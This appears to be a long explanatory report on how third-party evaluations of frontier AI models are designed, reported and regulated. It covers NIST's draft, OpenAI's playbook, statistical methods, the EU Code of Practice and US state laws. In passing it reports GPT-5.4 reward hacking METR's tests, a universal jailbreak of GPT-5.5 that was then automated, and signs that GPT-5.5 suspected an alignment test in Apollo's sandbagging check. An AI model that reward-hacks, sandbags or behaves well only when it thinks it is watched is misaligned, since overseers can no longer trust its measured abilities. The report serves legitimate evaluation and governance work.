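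Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how someone will use the result. They should then record whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or only by proxy. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model might find the answers online. An evaluator who gave a model a browser should therefore say so, even if the test had nothing to do with browsing.

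The draft recommends reporting results with confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A transcript can show whether a model solved a task, found the answer in a forgotten file or failed because a tool broke.

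Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports most of these practices but criticises the draft's focus on accuracy. Suppose two AI agents each complete 70% of a company's tasks, and a single run gives them the same score. One fails on the same tasks every time, so the company can give those to its employees. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the company cannot rely on it for any of them.

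The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They called these findings preliminary, and newer models may be more reliable, but evaluators would still need to run each task more than once to measure consistency. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

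They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort some measures more than others. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, almost all agents seemed better at predicting their own success. Evaluators who report how well a model predicts its own success should therefore say how they checked the answer key.

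The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adapted much of the NIST draft for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and completed its first guidance document in July 2026, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. Its *Best Practice* advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also record any change to their prompts or scoring rules between runs, the reason for it and its effect. Without that record, readers cannot tell how many prompts an evaluator tried before reporting the best score.

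The document does not cover how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network had already agreed that each evaluation needs its own description in a report and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They also agreed that report templates help, but did not agree on how flexible they should be. ISED cites CAISI's template as an example. It warns that strict templates could encourage evaluators to game them and that templates need room for different kinds of tests.

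### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook is mostly about the harness. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may succeed in one that tracks the model's earlier work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to decide what kind of claim they are making before choosing a harness.

When testing a claim about capability, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a skilled user could reasonably have. They should report the harness, tools, time, cost and computing budget, and explain why this setup is a fair substitute for real use. In OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long interaction so that the model keeps the information it needs. Testing without compaction would have underestimated the model.

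The budget can have just as large an effect. When the UK's AISI raised the limit in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI says that evaluators should report such a result as a lower bound, since nobody knows how the model would have performed with more tokens.

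To show that one model is better than another, evaluators should instead hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant, and use either the same harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The report should give these details and their known limitations. For its time horizons, for example, METR uses the same tasks and scoring methods for each batch of models, with a small set of standard harnesses. When it changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and retested models. However, a standard harness may suit some models better than others, so a fair comparison can still underestimate all of them.

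To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators should simulate the strongest attack a plausible attacker could carry out, and describe the safeguards, the attacker's methods and the resources available. While testing GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically, including in long conversations. A tester who only typed in harmful questions could have accurately reported that the model refused them without finding out how it responds to an expert.

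Suppose Larkfield, the invented evaluator from the earlier example, finds that Model K completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks and a competitor's model completes 9. If both used the same simple harness, Larkfield can say that Model K did slightly better under those conditions, but not that 12 is the most Model K can do. If the safeguards were on but nobody tried to get around them, the result also provides little evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker. Larkfield would need three different tests to support all three claims, and it should report which one it ran.

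OpenAI leaves out a fourth kind of claim, about what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. It says more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. This is a large omission for evaluators like Apollo Research, which mainly studies scheming.

### When successes do not count

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 is the playbook's best example of why a headline score is not enough. The first count of successful tasks gave the model a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited the test instead of doing the task. When METR excluded the reward-hacked successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

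Both calculations used the same model and the same answers. The difference came from a judgement about which successes were real, and a reader given only one figure could not have known how much depended on it. OpenAI wants evaluators to say which successes they rejected and why. They should also publish both estimates, as METR later did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that finds a way around a test may be showing a skill that matters. For example, extracting hidden answers does not show that a model can write the requested software, but it may show that the model is good at finding weaknesses in other people's systems.

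OpenAI wants reports to cover several other problems. A model may have seen the questions during training or found the answers online, which raises its score. Refusals lower the score, so evaluators should say how many tasks were affected. Some tasks are impossible because of a missing file or an unfair marking rule, while others contain a shortcut, such as a copy of the correct answer in the project's history.

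Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, is the hardest problem to detect. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these cases, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control cases. It may have answered honestly only because it thought someone was checking. Apollo reported both results, so readers could see why the high scores were weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appeared.

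### A developer's rules for its own assessors

OpenAI wrote the playbook partly for people who assess OpenAI. It probably knows better than any outsider which harness works best for its models, and an evaluator who ignored its advice could easily underestimate them. The advice on elicitation also does not make OpenAI's models look safer, because stronger harnesses and larger budgets tend to reveal more dangerous abilities.

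The playbook is weaker on matters where OpenAI's interests differ from those of readers. Its list of requirements for future standards omits payment, conflicts of interest and the developer's right to approve a report. Security and confidentiality concerns can also limit the details in a report. OpenAI's sample contract requires assessors to submit publications to the company for approval, so OpenAI could ask for a detailed report and then remove some of the details.

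OpenAI warns that evaluators could exaggerate a problem by giving a simulated attacker too many resources. This is true, since almost any safeguard will fail if an attacker has unlimited time. But a developer could make the same objection to any successful attack that embarrasses it. Evaluators can protect themselves by setting the attack budget before the test and explaining which real attackers could have those resources.

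OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models in Codex, its own harness. This makes sense because many customers use the models this way. OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible harness for comparing coding agents from different companies too, which could favour its own models. Evaluators could run each model in several harnesses and publish all the scores, which the playbook allows.

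OpenAI hopes its recommendations will influence national and international standards. Standards bodies have good reason to adopt much of the technical advice, but they should take the rules on independence and publication from another source. Evaluators who follow the playbook should say so and explain any departures from it, so that readers know how much the assessed company influenced the method.

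### How precise is a score?

The playbook's list of details to report also leaves out statistical uncertainty, which ISED thinks almost all evaluations should include. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator usually wants to know how well the model would do on all questions of that kind, and these 100 may be slightly easier or harder than average. ISED therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

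The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, produces the same range. Let *p* be the share of correct answers, *n* the number of questions and *z* the value for the chosen level of confidence, which is 1.96 for 95%. The middle of the interval and the distance from there to either end are:

> middle = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
>
> distance = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, the middle is 0.8178 and the distance is 0.0733, so the interval runs from 0.7445 to 0.8911. If evaluators drew many random sets of 100 questions from the same large pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's success rate on the whole pool. ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from another set of similar questions, but that range would be somewhat wider, because chance would affect the score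 on the second set too.

The middle of the interval is slightly below 83% because the method pulls extreme scores towards 50%. This adjustment matters most when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a model failed all 20 tasks in a hacking test, a simpler formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 16%. A success rate near 16% would be serious if an attacker can try hundreds of times, so failing all 20 tasks is much less reassuring than failing all of 2,000.

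Suppose a second model gets 87 of the 100 questions right. Its interval is about 79% to 92%, which overlaps with the first model's. ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is correct here, but overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant, because each interval allows for luck separately, and the two models are unlikely to have had opposite extremes of luck at the same time.

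A paired test is better if both models answered the same questions. Hard questions lower both scores, so comparing the models question by question removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. The test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

If two models score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whichever questions they got right. The evidence for the higher-scoring model is strongest if it answered the same 83 questions correctly and then four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either one, so the chance of all four favouring the same model would be 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. If the higher-scoring model instead got 14 questions right that the other got wrong, and got 10 wrong that the other got right, the chance of a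 gap at least that large would be about 54%.

With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would be about 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. In a paired test, the chance of such a gap between equally good models would be below 3%, no matter which questions each model got right. But someone might call the result a tie because the intervals still overlap slightly.

Readers can run a paired test only if the evaluator publishes results for each question, which is a good reason to follow NIST's suggestion about individual results. Evaluators can keep the questions private by numbering them and reporting which models got each one right.

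In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST used a more advanced method, generalised linear mixed models, to analyse the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This method can estimate the effects of a model's ability and a question's difficulty together. In many cases, it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques did. But the calculation is harder to explain, and a paired test is enough for many simple comparisons.

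None of these methods corrects for a bad test. Asking the same 100 questions ten times shows how consistent a model is, but the test still has only 100 different questions. The confidence intervals also leave out the effects of a poor harness, a wrong answer key or cheating. METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half because people read the model's work, and a confidence interval around the first estimate would not have shown that this review was needed.

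### What to withhold

Evaluators cannot publish everything that would help readers. ISED favours openness by default, with exceptions for three kinds of material.

Some tests contain hazardous content. A test of knowledge about weapons, for example, may include correct instructions for making them. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators created and checked the questions, and perhaps inventing harmless examples. McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact a real question. Their sample asks how to modify a pathogen, with the pathogen and the characteristic blacked out. They give the approximate number of words removed from the answer and note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see what kind of reasoning the test requires without learning how to make a weapon.

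Evaluators should also withhold attack methods that would help people misuse a model. They can report that they found a universal jailbreak, how long it took them to find and which safeguards it defeated, without including the prompts. Even a general description might help an attacker, so ISED wants evaluators to consider what readers could infer from it.

Test questions need protection because once they are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. Some evaluators add a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on the data. ISED prefers to keep part of the test private as well. If a model gets 90% on the public questions and 60% on similar private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones. Developers can also use published questions to generate thousands of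 similar ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators may need to withhold a large share, though experts still disagree about how much.

ISED suggests different versions of a report for three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other members of the network, can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including the exact weaknesses, so they can fix them.

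An evaluator who finds a jailbreak could, for example, report publicly that one method defeated the safeguards in all ten categories tested and that an expert needed six hours to find it. The evaluator would also describe the method to a government institute, so that the institute can check whether other companies' models have the same weakness. The developer would get the prompts and transcripts. If the developer fixes the problem, the evaluator can test the fix and update the public report without publishing the method.

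Layered disclosure could also help a developer hide bad results, since the public cannot see what is missing. STREAM partly guards against this by letting developers omit sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. McCaslin and colleagues apply this to proprietary methods as well as to hazardous information. The statement's value depends on how much access the independent party had and how independent it is. A statement describing what that party checked would be more useful than one confirming only that the developer had shared a document.

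Hazards and contamination can justify withholding a test's questions and methods, but they seldom justify withholding the result. An evaluator can almost always publish the number of questions, the score, its uncertainty and the model's version. If a report omits these too, readers should ask for a separate explanation.

### Records that software can fill in

STREAM and the other lists create work that evaluators may not do. Evaluation Cards are meant to avoid this problem by using software to fill in as much of the record as possible from public databases of benchmarks, models and results. The software already covers more than 5,800 models and 635 benchmarks. To design the cards, the researchers reviewed 748 papers, selected 52 and extracted 730 recommendations, which they grouped into five parts: design, preparation before the test, the test itself, later maintenance, and publication.

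The software assigns each score to a precise place in a hierarchy. The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is a family of mathematics tests. The score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one 500-question version, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. Another evaluator could report a much lower score "on MATH" without contradicting the first. *Evaluation Cards* distinguishes the two by recording the family, any collection that the benchmark belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part used and the scoring rule.

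The software also flags missing settings needed to repeat a test and measures how much of the expected documentation is available. It shows whether the developer or someone else reported a score, and flags scores from different sources that disagree or come from different setups. Researchers and policy readers see different versions of the same record.

An Evaluation Card can be incomplete. It collects whatever information is available and shows what is missing, and most published results lack some important settings. Under STREAM, by contrast, a report loses credit for a missing baseline even if the figures exist elsewhere. STREAM gives evaluators a stronger reason to write a complete report, while Evaluation Cards can cover thousands of results, even if their authors have never heard of the cards.

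Automatic collection cannot find pilot tests, plans made in advance or problems fixed halfway through if evaluators did not publish them. The researchers leave most of this to other tools, such as public registers of research plans. Some of the information about benchmarks comes from a language model that summarises papers and databases. Other software checks the summaries against their sources, but mistakes are still possible, and a tidy record could make the summaries look more reliable than they are.

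### Do templates help?

The evidence for these proposals comes mostly from expert opinion and other fields. McCaslin and colleagues cite reporting guidelines for clinical trials and reproducibility checklists in machine learning as precedents that helped. Small trials of AI templates have begun, but they mainly test whether people can use a template, and less whether it improves decisions.

Before finishing STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues had five people use it to score two recent reports. They wanted different readers to give the same report similar scores, and rewrote unclear criteria after seeing the results. This was a sensible check on the wording, but it did not show whether people who used STREAM understood the risks better than people who simply read the reports.

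*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete trial so far, of a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype combines a report template, modelled on business accounting, with three other tools. The first sets out who is responsible for each stage of an AI project, from the original idea to monitoring after launch. The second lists interview questions for everyone involved, including users and the people a system affects. The third is a scoring guide for comparing both the work and its results with good practice. The final report includes recommendations for improving the system.

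The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, one that labelled business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that the method was usable in different organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need to adapt the process to the organisation and that the timing of an assessment matters.

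This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers carried out both assessments themselves, so the trials do not show how well the tools work for people who did not design them. The outside experts judged the method but did not use it on a system. The trials also had no comparison group, and a skilled team might have found the same problems without the tools. Kim and colleagues say that larger and longer studies are needed. Neither system was a frontier model, so the results are more relevant to corporate auditors than to evaluators like METR.

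A better trial of a reporting template would measure its effect on readers. Researchers could take an evaluation with a known weakness, such as a hacking test in which the safeguards blocked half the tasks, and write it up once as an ordinary report and once using STREAM. They could randomly assign officials or corporate buyers to read one version, then count how many in each group notice the weakness and how many change their decision because of it. The trial should also measure how long people spend reading, because a busy official may miss a warning in a 23-item disclosure that would have been obvious in a one-page summary.

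## What laws, codes and company policies require

Audit cards and STREAM are voluntary. Laws and official codes have more force, but few called for the same disclosures in April 2025, when Staufer and colleagues surveyed 21 governance frameworks. Eight called for disclosures about integrity, and only two called for disclosures about access and resources. The EU has since finished a detailed code for developers of the most advanced models. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. New York also adopted a yearly audit requirement but removed it before the law took effect.

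### The survey of 21 frameworks

The survey covered six sets of official rules, six company policies and nine other documents, such as summit declarations and guidance from government institutes. Staufer and colleagues chose the documents for the importance of the jurisdiction, the authority of the institution and the document's direct influence on model evaluations. They made an exception for METR, which has no official authority but has published highly influential reports.

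A framework scored 1 on a feature of the audit card if it required or recommended reporting it. It scored 0 if it did neither, even if it mentioned that the feature was important. For company policies, the researchers scored whether the company disclosed the information. Adding up their scores gives these totals:

| Feature of the audit card | Frameworks that scored 1, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Review and communication | 16 |
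| What the auditors evaluated | 15 |
| How they evaluated it | 13 |
| Who the auditors were | 11 |
| Integrity | 8 |
| Access and resources | 2 |

Even these totals overstate how strong the rules were. One of the two frameworks with a point for access was the International AI Safety Report, a non-binding scientific review. Only one of the eight frameworks with a point for integrity, the EU's, was classed as an official regulation.

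Yes-or-no scoring treats a recommendation and a legal duty alike, and it gives a single point for a feature with several parts. The EU got the point for integrity, although Staufer and colleagues note in an appendix to their paper that the draft Code did not require developers to report evaluators' conflicts of interest. The point may reflect another part of the feature, or something in the EU's AI Act, which they scored together with the Code. They acknowledge that their method loses this kind of detail.

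Much of the material was also provisional. The American entry was President Biden's executive order, which the government had already repealed. Brazil's entry was a bill, Singapore's was optional guidance, and South Korea's was a law not due to take effect until January 2026. OpenAI's score came from a 2023 beta version of its safety policy. The EU's score came partly from the third draft of its Code of Practice, and the final version followed in July 2025.

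### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

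Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

A company that signs must assess at least four risks before it puts a model on the market: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its own staff test the model, and qualified, independent outside evaluators must also test it unless one of two exemptions applies.

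The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of its general and risk-relevant abilities. The developer may disregard small increases that do not add materially to the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a company's most capable new model probably could not. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, and so may never have had an outside evaluation. A developer could then release a similar model without any outsider having tested either.

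The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The think tank interface recommended a similar rule in its *Position Statement*, with a failed four-week search as the only exemption. It argued that outside assessment by default would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

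The Code does not specify what terms the developer must offer during its search. A company could, for example, demand the right to approve every publication and then report that no good evaluator had accepted. It would have to justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers, so whether this tactic worked would depend largely on how closely the office examined the search.

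### Who counts as qualified and independent

Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need to see them. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications, any one of which may be enough:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
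- having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

None of these is a certificate in evaluation, so the Code avoids the problem of certifying people in methods that are still changing. But it leaves the first judgement of an evaluator's competence to the developer. The accreditation scheme that interface wanted the AI Office to run would have moved some of that judgement to a public body.

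An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this. It does not seem to rule out payment, since a small fee need not make an evaluator dependent, but it sets no limit on how much an evaluator may earn from one client. Larkfield, the invented evaluator that gets 22% of its income from Northgate, would therefore be hard to classify.

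### Access, time and publication under the Code

The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the test, access can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators may also need relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most risks and methods. Larkfield's 18 days would fall just short of this, though it is not a fixed minimum.

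Many of these provisions depend on what is "adequate" or "appropriate", so developers and evaluators can disagree about them. A firmer rule bars the developer from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This makes it harder for a company to watch a test in progress and adjust the model to it.

A separate rule covers models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version available and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Developers can normally delay publication of a finding for no more than 30 business days, but can delay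 it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

The Code sets this time limit only for models on the market and sets none for evaluations before release, when an outside finding could still change the developer's decision.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must normally have sent the AI Office a Model Report. On outside evaluations, the report includes:

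- the relevant results, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources the evaluators received, unless they give this information to the office themselves;
- the reason for choosing those evaluators, or for having none;
- any available report by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow;
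- whether and how their input influenced the decision to release the model.

The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This requirement resembles the obsolescence criteria on an audit card, but applies to the developer's whole argument rather than a single test. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

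The Code now covers most of the audit card, including access, which almost every framework in the 2025 survey left out. But it still has the gap that Staufer and colleagues noticed in the draft. The developer has to explain its choice of evaluator, but the report does not have to include the evaluator's fee, contract terms or conflicts of interest. The AI Office would learn that Larkfield had enough expertise, but not that one of Larkfield's engineers used to work for Northgate.

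The public learns much less than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not mention outside evaluators. Customers and researchers therefore rely on the AI Office to read the full reports critically. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that the office had too few staff and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

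### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its duties on outside assessment apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess these risks and its safeguards, but the law does not require the company to use third parties. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report.

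If Northgate were a large developer, it could probably comply by writing that an outside company had tested Model K's hacking abilities before release. It would not have to name Larkfield or disclose the fee, the 18 days of access or the nine tests Larkfield did not complete. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

SB 53 is also narrower than many corporate audits, and would not cover a biased hiring tool. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

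The rules on redactions and false statements may help readers more. A developer can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers still may not learn whether the missing material affects the conclusions, though SecureBio discloses this in its own reports.

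Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could cover a company that announced outside evaluators had found its model safe when they had run out of time to finish testing it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must therefore state the extent of outside involvement under the New York law too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers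 must register with the state by that date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The audits that lawmakers removed

Both states came close to requiring audits. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not include it.

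The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted summary report and send one to the state, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted at the time that nobody had said publicly whether the planned amendments would keep the audit. The final version drops it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

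Audits of this kind would have been easier than judging whether a model is safe, because a published protocol contains the kind of verifiable claims that Cotra finds lacking. For example, if a company has promised to test each new model for cyber abilities before release, an auditor can check whether it did. But a company with an undemanding protocol would pass easily, as it might under ISO 42001.

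California's committee had a fair point about the shortage of auditors, but few firms will train people to do audits if nobody has to buy them. An audit requirement with a delayed start, which one auditor also recommended to Groves and colleagues, would give firms a reason to train auditors and time to do it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits of large online platforms, and New York City requires them for hiring tools.

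New York now plans to do some checking itself instead of using private audits. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, reported in November that a state research centre would check AI companies' work. The centre seems to be the one at the State University of New York at Binghamton, for which the state has announced $55 million. State testers would not depend on developers for fees, but they could still depend on them for access to unreleased models.

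Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum published its report on third-party assessments in August 2025, shortly after the EU's Code. The report describes what the Forum's members, all frontier developers, do or have considered doing, and sets no standards. It gives three purposes for outside assessments, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

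In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's own work. They might rerun tests, examine whether the tests measure the right ability, or check whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe. If a model scored just below the developer's threshold for automating AI research, for example, it would make sense to repeat those tests. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR mainly checked the reasoning. Reviewers can find a bad argument this way, but if they only read documents, they will not discover that a software fault lowered the scores.

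Assessments for robustness use different methods from the developer's. Evaluators may run their own tests, as METR and Apollo Research do, or try to get around the safeguards. If two teams reach the same conclusion using different methods, it is less likely to result from a flaw in one of them. The Forum adds that a company's own staff can sometimes do this work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. That is a loose use of "third-party", and such staff would not meet the EU Code's definition of independence.

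Supplementation means adding outside expertise to the developer's team. A company without a virologist might hire one to design a test for internal use. The virologist may greatly improve the test, but is not hired to check the company's claims.

California's SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator", so in the reports the law requires, a developer might count the virologist as well as an organisation that tested the finished model independently. A statement that "four outside organisations" took part would be more informative if it included the number that had checked the developer's conclusions.

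The Forum expects assessors to have rigorous methods and expertise in the relevant risk, and to show they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve them, based partly on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. The report does not propose open calls, published selection criteria or selection by an outside body, and it lists accreditation as future work. It advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary, whereas the EU's Code bases access on what evaluators need to do the test properly. The two approaches could lead to the same access in practice, but the Forum's gives developers more reason to refuse a request.

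### Who controls publication

The Forum's report does not settle who decides whether a finding becomes public. It mentions protocols for sharing findings only as something the field still has to develop. For now, who decides mostly depends on each evaluator's contract, with terms ranging from OpenAI's approval clause to the stronger rights METR obtained from Anthropic. The six company policies in the 2025 survey disclosed little about the terms of outside work. None scored a point for access, and those of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also scored nothing on integrity.

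OpenAI's approval clause might be compatible with the EU's definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be free from the developer's control when they reach conclusions. A company can allow that and still control what they publish. The Code says developers should attach evaluators' reports in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publication, but this is subject to existing confidentiality duties. A strict contract could therefore keep an evaluator's own report from the AI Office. The office should still receive the relevant results, but in the developer's words.

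### What each text requires

The table shows which items on the audit card developers have to report. In the EU column, "binding" means binding on companies that have signed the Code. "Optional" means the developer or evaluator decides whether to disclose the item.

| Feature | EU Code, to the AI Office | SB 53 and RAISE Act, to the public | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors were | Binding: why they were qualified | Binding: extent of outside involvement. Optional: names and expertise | Optional |
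| What they evaluated | Binding | Binding in summary, for catastrophic risks only | Recommended in general terms |
| How they evaluated it | Binding, with samples | Optional beyond a summary | Recommended |
| Access and resources | Binding | Optional | Optional |
| Integrity | Binding: reason for the choice. Optional: pay, contract terms and conflicts | Optional | Optional |
| Review and communication | Binding: effect on the release decision. Optional: outside review of the report | Binding: a way to contact the developer, and reasons for redactions | Recommended: clear findings. Optional: publication |

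New York could fill some of the gaps in its requirements without passing another law. The new office that enforces the RAISE Act may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState. It could ask large developers to name their evaluators, or to disclose how much they paid them and whether the developer had the right to block publication. It would have a weaker case for restoring the yearly audit, which lawmakers had removed.

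## What evaluation reports on frontier models disclose

Evaluators and developers can publish more than the law requires, and researchers have checked what they do publish. Some teams have read a small number of reports closely, one has used software to collect more than 100,000 test scores, and another rates companies on their openness. Most of these surveys cover developers' own documents, with or without outside evaluators' reports, so not all of the findings apply to third-party work.

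### Twenty reports from 2023 to early 2025

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems against their audit card, some from developers and some from outside organisations. Mistral published the oldest in October 2023 and DeepSeek the newest in February 2025. They gave each report 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none on each of the card's nine items (three principles and six features).

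The average score was 0.86, slightly below minimal. Scores were highest for stating limitations (1.30), describing what the evaluators tested (1.25) and explaining how they tested it (1.15). The lowest scores were for access and resources (0.35) and for integrity (0.15), which covers the choice of evaluators, their pay and their conflicts of interest. No report got full marks in either area.

Some of the higher average scores reflect disclosures with little detail. Eighteen of the 20 reports discuss limitations, but usually in general terms. Cohere's report on its Aya model is an exception. It discusses in detail the weaknesses in its prompts, how well the methods carry over to other languages, and whether others could reproduce the results. A 2024 OpenAI system card mentions limits on what the testers covered, such as classified information, but no substantial limits of the procedure itself.

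The average score for review and communication was 1.10, but only four reports disclosed whether anyone had checked the work before publication, and only five explained how to send corrections. The item also covers summaries and definitions of key terms, which are easier to provide, so a fair score is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the work. Similarly, 12 reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as earlier evaluations or a particular perspective on AI.

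None of the 20 reports had obsolescence criteria, so none told later readers when its findings would stop applying.

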